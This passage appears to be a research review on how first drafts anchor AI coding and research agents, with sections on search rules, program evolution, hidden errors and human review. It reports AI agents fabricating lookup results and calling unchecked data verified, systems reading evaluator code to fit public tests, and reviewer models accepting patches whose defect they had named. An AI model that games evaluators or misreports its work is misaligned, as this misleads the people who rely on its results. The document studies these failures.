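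AdaptiveSearch had a mean improvement of 0.208, higher than any of the other six agents. Its whole advantage over Autoresearch came from the sparse tasks, where it scored 0.071, twice Autoresearch's score. On the dense tasks it scored slightly lower, 0.345 against 0.349. The result supports the idea that a stalled search should broaden. But AdaptiveSearch needs a test on new tasks, because Zou and colleagues designed it after seeing how the other agents did on the same 18 tasks, and one of its thresholds uses distances measured in those earlier runs.

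The new branches are also not fresh starts. They normally grow from programs that the greedy phase produced, so they can inherit its mistakes.

### What distance and diversity predict

Reach is the largest distance between the starting code and any valid version. Here the starting code is a supplied baseline, so reach does not measure how far an agent moved from its own first idea.

OpenEvolve produced the most families of similar code but had the lowest Reach. This is possible because the number of families does not depend on how far apart they are, and a small difference between embeddings is enough to separate two of them. OpenEvolve's design may also encourage this combination. Its archive reserves places for programs of different lengths and edit distances, which preserves variants that would otherwise be discarded, but it draws 70% of parents from a list of the best programs found so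 far, so it can collect many variations on its early successes. Nearly all of the variety came from the dense tasks, where OpenEvolve produced 13.4 families per 100 valid steps. On the sparse tasks it produced 2.6, fewer than two of the other agents did.

Over all 324 runs, the number of families per step had almost no correlation with improvement (0.012), while Reach had a weak positive one (0.115, p = 0.039). This is weak evidence that anchoring limits performance. The correlations suggest that moving away from the starting code helps and trying many kinds of solution does not, but Reach was one of twelve measures. If twelve independent measures had no relation to performance, at least one would still reach this level of significance 38% of the time.

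The correlation is also close to zero within each half of the tasks, at 0.043 for the dense ones and 0.026 for the sparse ones. Five of the six agents moved further on the dense tasks, where improvements were also larger, so the overall correlation may mostly reflect differences between tasks. Among the individual agents, only AIDE showed a significant correlation (0.329).

Even a strong correlation would not show that distance causes success. Autoresearch builds on a change only when it raises the score, so a run with many successes ends up further from the start. Code length may also matter, because a program's embedding is the sum of the embeddings of its successive stretches of code, so a program can gain Reach just by growing longer.

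The lack of a correlation for families is no better evidence that diversity is useless, because code that looks different may still take the same approach. In a sample of 1,620 steps that one person labelled by hand, all six agents mostly changed the training recipe, such as the loss function or the optimizer. The search rule evidently had a limited effect on the kind of change GPT-5.4 proposed. FML-bench did not vary the baseline within a task, so it does not test anchoring by changing the first draft.

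### Search rules around a stronger agent

The shared editor in FML-bench makes one model call per edit, while the coding agents that Brilliantov and colleagues tested can inspect the data, run commands and fix errors within one long session. Giving strong models this access improved their results more than anything else in the study. The researchers then asked whether adding a search rule would improve the results further.

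The tests used GLM 5.2, a strong open-weight model, on 29 competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past Kaggle contests. Each run had 24 hours and one GPU. Each solution in the tree comes from one session of up to six hours, which produces code, a validation score and a written description of the design. In the next session, the model reads the parent solution's files and either refines the design or changes direction.

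Brilliantov and colleagues compared four ways to choose the parent. A chain always extends the latest solution, a greedy search extends the best one, and UCB1 uses the formula above. In best-of-n, no session sees any other. The table gives the average percentage of entries on the human leaderboard that each method beat, first with the solution it chose by validation score and then with the best solution it had produced:

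| Method | Chosen solution | Best solution produced | Selection gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Best-of-n | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| One 24-hour session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |

No search rule did significantly better than another. The largest difference was UCB1's 2.71-point lead over best-of-n, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.44 to 6.60, so a sizeable advantage for UCB1 remains possible. A more relevant comparison for anchoring is the chain, where every later session inherits something from the first draft, against best-of-n, where no session inherits anything. The chain finished 0.51 points ahead (−3.27 to 4.66). If inheriting a draft did great harm, best-of-n should have scored clearly higher.

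### What the selection gap hides

The best solutions that best-of-n produced beat 71.0% of human entries, while the chain's best solutions beat 66.9%. Independent sessions seem to find better solutions than sessions that build on one another, but best-of-n loses this advantage when it chooses which solution to submit. The confidence intervals for the two figures barely overlap, though the study reports no direct test of the difference.

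Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that best-of-n chooses badly because each session picks its own validation data, so the scores are not comparable. To fix this, they had one session write a simple baseline with a careful validation procedure, then started all later sessions from it, still without seeing each other's work. In 12-hour runs, the gap between the best solution produced and the one chosen shrank from 5.4 to 2.0 points. But the best solution's score also fell from 68.0 to 63.3, and this time the confidence intervals do not overlap. The chosen solution scored 61.2, compared with 62.6 without the baseline.

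This is the strongest sign of anchoring among the tree-search experiments, because the model and total time stayed the same but the sessions now began with a simple solution. It is not conclusive, since the baseline session used some of the 12 hours. The stricter validation rules are a less likely cause, because adding such rules to the prompt without a baseline left the best solution almost unchanged, at 67.6.

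### An agent that runs its own search

Malena, in the last row of the earlier table, is a single session that works for the full 24 hours. The software around it does little more than provide tools, record submissions and tell it to continue whenever it stops. Malena has its earlier attempts in its context, which made models stick to their answers in the experiments on single questions. Even so, its medal rate was 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points higher than those of the four search rules, and all four differences were significant.

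Much of Malena's lead comes from better selection. Its best solutions were hardly better than those of best-of-n (71.2 against 71.0), but it can compare solutions more reliably because it reuses the same validation procedure.

The team compared Malena with four published systems that add more components around the model, using 30 competitions. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of attempts, while the best of the other systems won them in 47.1%. With Kimi K3, another strong open-weight model, a system called Arbor matched Malena's medal rate of 60%. With the much smaller Gemma 4 31B, however, the tree search system MLEvolve beat 42.9% of human entries, while Malena beat only 32.4%, so a search rule imposed from outside can still help a weaker model. Malena's developers ran these comparisons themselves, although they also fixed faults in the rival systems and tried other settings for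 them.

To see how Malena searches, Brilliantov and colleagues had a model label the techniques in successive snapshots of its code on ten competitions. Early snapshots covered all stages of the work, from preparing data to training, while later ones concentrated more on combining models and choosing between them. Malena and MLEvolve used the rarest techniques, meaning those that appeared in the fewest runs on the same competition. In a contest on grading eye disease, Malena used its own predictions for unlabelled images as training data. It arrived at this technique with two different language models, and no run of AiScientist, MLEvolve or the shorter sessions used it.

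Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that a capable agent does not need an external search rule, but their own example leaves room for doubt. In the whale competition, Malena settled within the first 17 of 80 snapshots on a design that turned each photograph into an embedding and then looked up the most similar known whales. In the other 63 snapshots, it swapped the underlying network, raised the image resolution, adjusted thresholds and combined models, but never changed the design. Malena may have been anchored to this design, or it may have found a good one early. Distinguishing between these explanations would require starting Malena from a different design.

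Advice to change direction did not help either. In a 12-hour test on 14 competitions, Malena could consult eight written guides, one of which explained how to recognise a stall and switch to another approach. It scored 58.1 with the guides and 58.8 without them. The agent decided for itself whether to read them, so this is a weaker intervention than the forced switch in AdaptiveSearch.

### When the score cannot reveal a wrong premise

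All these comparisons judge a solution by a score. Nam and colleagues describe a run in which the program built its input features from the column it was supposed to predict. Validation accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8%, while accuracy on the test data fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. A tree search that ranks programs only by validation score would rank this one first and build on it. The test exposed the mistake because the test data lacked that column, but it would not catch a premise that is true in both datasets and false in the real world.

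A flawed benchmark can also hide the effect of the starting draft, because a run that finds the answers can score well from any first draft. Three of the 29 competitions in the comparison of search rules contained answers that the agents should not have had. In one, the agent had to outline structures in images of kidney tissue, and the test folder included the correct outlines. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired these tasks before comparing Malena with the published systems, but the comparison of search rules used the original versions.

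## How program evolution returns to the same forms

In tree search, the rule that picks which solution to extend can leave a good approach undeveloped. Program evolution has such a rule too, but it also depends on a model to write every change. A model that changes a program hundreds of times often produces the same few structures, even when no score guides it.

### One round of evolution

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that runs as follows:

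1. The system draws a parent from its database, along with some other programs that serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the instructions.
3. A language model proposes edits, each of which quotes a passage of the parent and gives a replacement.
4. The system applies the edits, runs the child and scores it.
5. The child enters the database, where later rounds may draw it as a parent.

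A child program inherits every passage the model does not replace. Code outside the parts marked for change stays the same, so a mistake there reaches every descendant. The starting program must be complete, but it can consist of one-line functions that return constants. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes the usual starting program as naive and unoptimised.

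According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores go back into the database, where islands and archives preserve some variety. Open-source successors such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve follow the same pattern. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open-source successor, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

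These systems judge a program mainly by its own score. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *AGAR*, write the value of a new child, leaving aside terms for the population as a whole, as

value = improvement over the parent + γ × V(child)

V(child) is an estimate of what the child's descendants will achieve, and γ is the weight on that estimate. In every earlier system Li and colleagues know of, γ is in effect zero, so a new approach with untuned constants ranks below a polished version of the old one, however good its descendants might be. The upper-confidence rule that Brilliantov and colleagues tested in tree search credits a parent with its best descendant, but only after that descendant exists. Li and colleagues did not isolate the effect of raising γ, so nobody knows how much ignoring future descendants worsens results.

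### Mutation without a score

Gurkan and colleagues left out scoring to isolate the model's part in program evolution. Their programs steer an agent around a grid and are written in a small language with conditions, loops and sequences. At each step, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite received the current program, the rules of the language and a line asking for a changed version. Any valid answer became the program for the next step, whatever it made the agent do. They ran 150 chains of 300 steps, one for each combination of 50 instructions and three starting programs.

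They counted both full programs and skeletons. For example, the program `IF(IS_WALL(LEFT), TURN_RIGHT, MOVE_FORWARD)` has the skeleton `IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)`. Nearly 200 different programs share that skeleton, so a chain can produce a new program at every step without changing the skeleton.

In 71% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 100 distinct programs in 300 steps. In 87%, it produced fewer than 20 distinct skeletons, so over 93% of the mutations in those chains led to a structure the chain had already visited. Most chains produced nearly all their variety in the first 50 to 100 steps, and some eventually alternated between two programs. The prompt contained no history, so the model had no information about which programs had already appeared. If it usually turns program A into B and B into A, the chain alternates until an unlikely sample breaks the pattern.

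For comparison, the researchers ran 150 chains with a classical mutation operator, which replaces a random branch of the program with a randomly generated one. These chains averaged about 270 programs and 143 skeletons, so the language allowed plenty of variety. The comparison is not quite even, because the classical operator can replace most of a program in one step, whereas many of the 50 instructions were to make a slight or minor change.

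The wording of the instruction had a very large effect. The table gives averages over 30 chains for each of four instructions, all from the same starting program:

| Instruction asked for | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| a program "slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |

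With the first instruction, the model varied its programs about as much as the random operator did. But the effect of an instruction's wording is hard to predict. From the small starting program, a request for "structural changes" led to 124 programs, while a request for "a change to the existing structure" led to 28.

Variety also differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. Reasoning increased variety in both models that ran with and without it. Each model had only one chain per instruction, so the ranking is rough, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the extremes. Returning to the same forms is therefore common among these models, but it doesn't happen with every model or prompt.

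### What the starting program changed

The paper lists the counts for every instruction and starting program in the main experiment, which give these medians:

| Starting program | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 37 | 7 |
| Medium | 39.5 | 5 |
| Large | 150 | 9 |

The starting program made little difference to the number of skeletons a chain visited, so the narrowness comes from the model and the instruction. This looks like model preference, but two chains can each visit seven skeletons and share none, and Gurkan and colleagues do not compare the final skeletons of chains that started from different drafts.

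Five of the instructions, all asking for slight, minor or small changes, each led to exactly 4 programs from the small starting program. From the large one, they each led to between 155 and 241 programs, in only 4 to 7 skeletons. If the chains had soon reached the same structures, the model should have filled them in a similar number of ways. The counts suggest, indirectly, that the chains from the large program stayed in large structures, which have more places where a detail can vary.

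Some chains never left the structure they started with. The 30 chains instructed to apply a small mutation averaged 1.7 skeletons each, including the first, so at least a quarter of them kept the starting skeleton for all 300 steps. The headline figure counts these steps as revisits, although the chains had stayed in place. No score favoured the starting structure, so it did not survive on merit. Each step followed an instruction to change little, but 300 small changes could have added up to a different structure.

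The model's preferences thus explain why a chain visits so few structures, but the first draft probably has a large influence on which ones it visits, at least when the prompt asks for small changes. Comparing the final skeletons from the three starting programs would test this directly.

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite experiment, keeping the start fixed and changing the model. They gave 15 models the same initial population on each of eight tasks, such as finding short routes and discovering equations, and ran 30 generations of ten candidates. The models reached very different final scores, even when they had been about equally good at the task without a search, so the start alone evidently does not determine the result. The experiment cannot measure anchoring because the initial population for each task never varied. The models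 are also mostly from 2024.

The successful models in that study made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of good solutions, while some weaker models kept producing novel candidates that brought no improvement. The frequency of improvements predicted the final score and average novelty did not, though the first result is partly circular, since a run that improves on its best score more often tends to end higher. Staying close to a good program can therefore be a sign of effective search.

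### What a hundred rounds add

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examines complete runs that included scoring. Its dataset, EvoTrace, contains 121 runs of 100 rounds each, from four systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five models. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical, such as packing circles into a square, and ten are programming contest problems where solutions earn higher or lower scores rather than having a single right answer. A companion tool, EvoReplay, reconstructs any point in a run so that researchers can repeat it or change something.

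The lineage of the best program was short, with a median depth of 6 on the mathematical tasks and 4 on the contest problems. A typical run produced about 100 programs, so most of them contributed nothing to the winner. Short lineages are consistent with anchoring, but lineages of this length would also arise if every new program drew its parent at random from all the earlier ones. The expected depth of the nth new program would then be

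1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The median run found its best program after about 75 rounds on the mathematical tasks and 49 on the contest problems. For those round counts, the formula gives depths of 4.9 and 4.5. The observed depths are fairly close to these values, so they are weak evidence about the draft's influence. Moreover, in round 94 of one ShinkaEvolve run, the model turned a parent that was apparently little more than a placeholder comment into a 127-line optimiser in a single step.

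Only 1,075 of about 10,500 edits replaced a core part of the algorithm with a different approach, while changes to numerical settings were the most common type. These counts come from a language model that sorted the edits into nine overlapping types, and its labels exactly matched a human's on 74.5% of a sample of 200. Edits that replaced a core part had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score, and edits that added or removed an outside library had 3.58 times the odds. The searches made few edits of the kinds that most often helped. Changes to settings were still useful, since they made up a larger share of record-setting edits than of all edits.

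Deleted code often came back. In the median run, about 30% of added lines had been deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five rounds before. In one run, a setting of 0.99992 was replaced by 0.99988, returned within five rounds, then disappeared and returned again. The share of returning lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs.

According to an appendix, the 30% includes lines that differ only in their numbers and changes to comments or spacing, although the main text describes the matches as exact. The growth over time may also be partly automatic, because the stock of deleted lines gets larger with every round, which raises the chance of matching one.

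Code could return because the draft kept pulling the search back. It could also return because the model tended to write the same constants and loops whatever the draft contained, or because it undid changes that had failed. Many of the returning lines may have entered the program after the draft. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to start runs from different drafts and count how many of the returning lines date from the draft. Pelleriti and colleagues compared systems and models but did not compare drafts.

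Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether record-setting programs were due to luck. For 36 of them, they sent the original prompt to a model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran but almost never matched the original, and in the median case they reached 76% of its score. The paper's conclusion that the gain is broadly reproducible does not follow, because it compares the new programs with the record and not with the record's parent. If the parent had already reached 95% of the record, a program at 76% would be worse than the parent.

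### Tuning one program from the middle of a run

To find out how much of the progress came from new structure, Pelleriti and colleagues treat a program as a structure s with a set of numerical settings. They define the tuning gap of a structure as

tuning gap = best score of the whole run − best score from tuning s alone

If the gap is zero or negative, adjusting the numbers in that one program would have done as well as the complete run.

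Researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a model identify the adjustable numbers, usually about six per program. An optimiser then tried 24 combinations of values, using earlier results to choose later ones. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 of them, the researchers compared the tuned score with the run's final best score, and tuning matched or exceeded it in 13 cases. The most extreme case was a geometry problem about placing points so that the smallest triangle between them is as large as possible. Evolution had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning a program from the middle of the same run reached 0.886.

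These results suggest that many runs settle on an approach by the middle and spend the later rounds adjusting it, though not very well. Anchoring could explain this, but a search should also stop changing its approach once it has found a good one. A program from the middle of a run reflects everything the search has found by then, so the test provides little evidence about the first draft. Tuning the starting program in the same way would show how much the early rounds had added to it.

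### Scores on tests the search never saw

During a run on a contest problem, the search sees only a public score. The contest ranks entries on private tests. Pelleriti and colleagues ran the starting program and the final one on the private tests for 30 combinations of system and problem:

| System | Runs scored | Private score rose | Private score fell | No change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
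| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

By these counts, three of the four systems got worse on at least 30% of their problems, although the paper's text gives the number as two. In the 12 runs with no change, the final program did no better on the private tests than the starting program.

Some of the individual changes were very large. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, even though ShinkaEvolve's public score had risen. On another, three of the four systems lost points, which suggests that the public tests for some problems are easy to fit. Some systems make such fitting easier. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Autonomy Belongs* that EvoX and two other systems direct their components to read the evaluator's source code.

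Fitting the public tests also complicates the changed-draft test. Searches from two different drafts could reach the same public score because both fitted the same visible cases, yet perform very differently on new cases. Comparisons of starting points in program evolution should therefore use private scores as well.

### Descendants that go far beyond the first programs

Some runs produce programs much better than the ones they started with. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it beat the best known construction about 20% of the time. Novikov and colleagues report that evolution can find programs that differ substantially from the initial ones in both syntax and function.

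A later progress report, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes large gains in applied work. In one project, a neural network found workable solutions to 14% of electricity-grid problems before evolution and over 88% after. In another, evolution produced delivery routes 10.4% more efficient than those from a heavily optimised earlier method. The company chose these examples and does not list the runs that stalled. Large gains could also come from better settings rather than a new approach. Still, these cases show that a search can sometimes improve greatly on a weak start.

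The kissing number in 11 dimensions is the largest number of equal spheres that can all touch a central one. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, spent $20 per method on the same problem. Independent first proposals from Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 438 at best, and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. Gideoni et al. note that a model's initial answers to this problem usually fail to build on known arrangements, so improving them step by step should help.

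The gap between 438 and 593 overstates the benefit of evolution, because AlphaEvolve probably had a far larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts. ShinkaEvolve also evolves programs, and it did worse here than independent sampling. Across nine mathematical problems, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. A second simple method, which showed the model earlier programs chosen at random regardless of score, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so these counts are uncertain. But its near-even split with independent sampling suggests that building on earlier programs is neither very harmful nor indispensable.

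The prompt affected the outcome even when the starting program stayed the same. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve reached the best published result in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, and in one of three with a plain prompt.

On one of the nine problems, which concerns a function and its Fourier transform, every method reached the same bound of 0.3521, where lower is better. The methods converged because of how the problem was formulated, not because of a shared draft or a model's preference for one form. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to let the search cover a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. The searches could not have made this change because the formulation was part of the evaluator.

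## When checks miss an error carried over from the start

A mistake can be in something the search cannot change, such as the formulation of the Fourier problem. If the first draft makes a wrong assumption about the task or the data, every later version can inherit it, and a search that works correctly can end with a wrong result that everyone accepts, even if nobody has concealed anything.

### Four conditions for a hidden error

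An error in a draft can come to light in four ways. Another candidate may lack it and give a different result, a verifier may reject the programs that contain it, a revision may remove it, or a person may notice it before approving the result. It stays hidden to the end when all four fail:

1. The candidates share the error, so comparing them reveals nothing.
2. The verifier does not test for it.
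3. Revision improves the solution in other ways and leaves the error in place.
4. The people who approve the result see only the surviving solution, and nothing in it looks wrong to them.

The gap program can meet all of these conditions. It assumes that readings arrive in time order. If 5% of a model's attempts sort the readings first, the probability that all eight attempts in a best-of-8 run make this assumption is 0.95⁸, or 66%. Even if one attempt does sort, every test list is already in order, so it scores no higher than the others and loses a tie-break on speed. The first condition therefore matters less than it seems to when the second holds.

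Five rounds of revision then add clearer names, a docstring and a check for empty lists. If each round has a 3% chance of prompting a check that the readings are in order, the chance that the assumption remains unquestioned after all five is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. The engineer who approves the program sees tidy code that passes every test and gives a plausible answer on data from last week, when the station's connection didn't drop. If one of the original eight programs sorted its input, the engineer doesn't find out.

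A single exact test supplied from outside would catch the error at the second step. Someone who knows how the station works supplies the readings 0, 10, 5 and the expected answer, 5. In 34% of runs, at least one of the eight attempts passes, and the system keeps that one. In the other 66%, all eight fail, which leaves the program unrepaired but shows that something is wrong. The expected answer has to come from knowledge of the station, because a model that writes the test by reading the draft may well put down 10.

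Extra checks add little if they tend to miss the same errors, as the judges of the MATH-500 answers did. Suppose half the errors are obvious and half are obscure, and each of three checks independently misses 10% of the obvious ones and 90% of the obscure ones. Then 36.5% of all errors get past all three checks, and nearly all of those are obscure. If each check independently missed half of all errors, whether obvious or obscure, 12.5% would get past.

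### Why stable runs can still be wrong

Another option is to run the system several times and trust an answer that recurs. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked inside a model for signs that repeated runs had settled. Their agent used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, to attempt 100 questions from HotpotQA ten times each. Many HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document. At each step, the agent wrote a thought, took an action such as a search, and read the result. At the fourth step, they recorded the model's hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers that one layer of the network computes for the latest token, and measured how similar these lists were across each question's ten runs.

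Where the states were more similar, the runs also varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35). Much of this correlation arose because runs that had retrieved similar text had similar states and behaved similarly. It disappeared once the researchers controlled for overlap in the text, and it was also absent on the harder half of the questions.

The similarity measure did not separate right answers from wrong ones. On 62 questions, the agent was right at least 80% of the time. On another 21, it was right at most 20% of the time and usually gave the same wrong answer. The average similarity was 0.903 in the first group and 0.932 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

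The scoring weakens this comparison. The group sizes are consistent with a strict text-matching rule, under which the agent's accuracy was 70%. In a later experiment with a more lenient rule, the standard agent scored 92.3% on 100 HotpotQA questions. Some of the 21 "confidently wrong" answers may therefore have been correct but worded unexpectedly. If so, it is not surprising that the two groups look alike.

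Runs can give the same wrong answer however they are scored, just as the samples in best-of-n can. Agreement is informative only to the extent that the model repeats right answers more often than wrong ones, which varies with the task. Under the strict scoring, the agent was mostly right on 62 (75%) of the 83 questions it answered consistently, barely better than its overall accuracy.

An agent can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When Mehta and Datta told the agent at the third step to commit to a strategy, the number of steps varied 28% less than with neutral text of the same length. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral text and 92.3% with neither. They suggest using the similarity measure to decide which questions need more samples or review, and a separate verifier to check correctness. Despite the paper's title, their experiments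 did not directly observe the agent rejecting evidence that should have changed its answer.

### Contrary evidence in failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems back to the earliest error that led to each failure. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and in most of the runs another 67% of the run's length typically passed before the failure became visible. Of these errors, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, 26% were fabrications, such as the result of a lookup that no agent had performed, and 11% were observations that an agent had misread or dropped.

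In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One verifier, for example, noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

Agents responded to some sign of trouble in 34 runs, usually by replanning or retrying. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent returned to the same loop in another form. This is an example of the third condition in a setting that didn't involve revising prose or code.

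These numbers come only from failed runs. If an agent notices contrary evidence and recovers, the run probably succeeds and never enters the sample, so the study cannot show how often agents ignore such evidence in general. The annotator was a language model, Claude, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of its agreement with human annotators on their protocol. Claude's choice of origin was within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the 88 runs that had one. A reader who knows that a run failed can also easily see significance in a line that looked minor at the time.

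Human labels can also miss the source of a failure. In 25 of 58 runs from one collection, a content filter crashed the lead agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labeled the collection blamed one of the other agents in 21 of those 25 runs.

The annotator also judged which controls could have observed and reached each error, and which one was the most direct:

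| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
| Task description and limits fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Re-checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 |
| Rule for ending stalled runs | 40% | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
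| Tests | 21% | 8 |

Nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place, so the percentages are informed guesses. Tests rank low, perhaps because most of the tasks were questions that required research, and a program can check the answer to such a question only if it already contains the correct one.

An independent judge can also notice an error and still accept the work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) describes Claude 5.5 models reviewing plausible but wrong patches. At high effort, the Haiku model accepted 28 of them, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. The reviewer may have decided that the request did not require the behaviour in question, which would be a disagreement about the task.

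Whether a reviewer model finds an error depends heavily on the kind of error. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found five planted textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error, in every run. Detection of bugs that require knowledge of the field ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. One function interpolated rates with the wrong method. In all five runs, the reviewer raised an assumption about sorting instead and declared the code correct. A reviewer model might therefore catch the fault in the gap program fairly easily, because unsorted input is a standard concern. It would struggle more with an assumption that the station never resets its clock.

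### How well people find errors in drafts

People find most planted errors when their only task is to look for them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review article, describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues with 200 radiology reports, none of them drafted by AI. The errors the researchers planted were omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists missed 10.7% of the errors, and attending physicians and residents missed 20.0%.

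For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked errors in reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted in each. On reports with five to seven planted errors, they logged 4.2 per reading, so they must have missed at least 16%. They also judged 71% of the invented findings to be clinically insignificant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to matter. A reviewer can therefore notice an error and leave it uncorrected because it seems harmless.

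Editing a draft differs from only checking it, because the editor also has to finish the document. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians edited AI drafts of discharge notes. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians deleted the passage, and the least experienced one left it in. The model made this error on its own, and a single case is not enough to establish a miss rate.

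*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) used a more controlled design. Three radiologists reported on 20 chest scans, working either in the usual way or from a simulated AI draft. Half the drafts contained one to three planted errors, and an independent radiologist checked the signed reports for clinically significant mistakes. The study included only about 15 readings of faulty drafts, far too few to estimate a miss rate precisely.

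Review removes many errors from clinical notes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. A hidden assumption is an omission of this kind, as in the gap program, where no line states that the readings are in order. Checking also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how errors and unnecessary details in AI-drafted replies gave physicians more to edit.

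The evidence on programmers is less clear. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files with planted faults. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% when the code was complex. But their eye movements were no shorter, which suggests that they did not read more thoroughly. The researchers did not count how many faults participants found, so the extra time may not have helped.

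*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) comes closest to a comparison with reviewers who form their own view first. In it, 29 professional developers reviewed code unaided, with a GPT-4 review as a starting point, or with a complete review that the researchers had written and disguised as the model's. On average, developers kept 89% of the issues in the model's review. They also concentrated on the places mentioned there and may have overlooked others, and starting from the model's review did not clearly make their own reviews better or faster. This is some evidence that what people see first directs their attention, but the developers saw another reviewer's opinion first, which is not the same as reading a draft before solving the problem. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (October 2026) still listed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, among the subjects that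 need controlled studies of AI-written code.

When work fails an exact test, the reviewer knows it contains an error and only has to find it. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students who asked a model for short C programs. Whenever the model produced a correct program, the system tried to replace it with a version that compiled but failed hidden tests, and then showed the student the failed cases. After these planted bugs, students more often edited the code directly and more often succeeded on the next attempt than after failures that arose from their own prompts.

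### Research without an exact check

Someone can always work out the right answer for the gap program, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider work where nobody can. They examine a plan in which AI agents take over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. People would then use the findings to judge whether the next, more capable agent is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues assume throughout that the research agents are not secretly working against humans.

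Bowkis and colleagues begin with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. One example is deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a model's behaviour in real use. If people train agents on flawed judgements, the agents learn to produce work that people approve of even when it contains mistakes. The errors left after review will then mostly be those that reviewers are worst at noticing, like the obscure errors that get past three similar checks. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with agents than with human researchers, partly because agents make mistakes no human would think to look for and produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

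Even if every individual result is correct, the results are not independent, because agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal), but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave.

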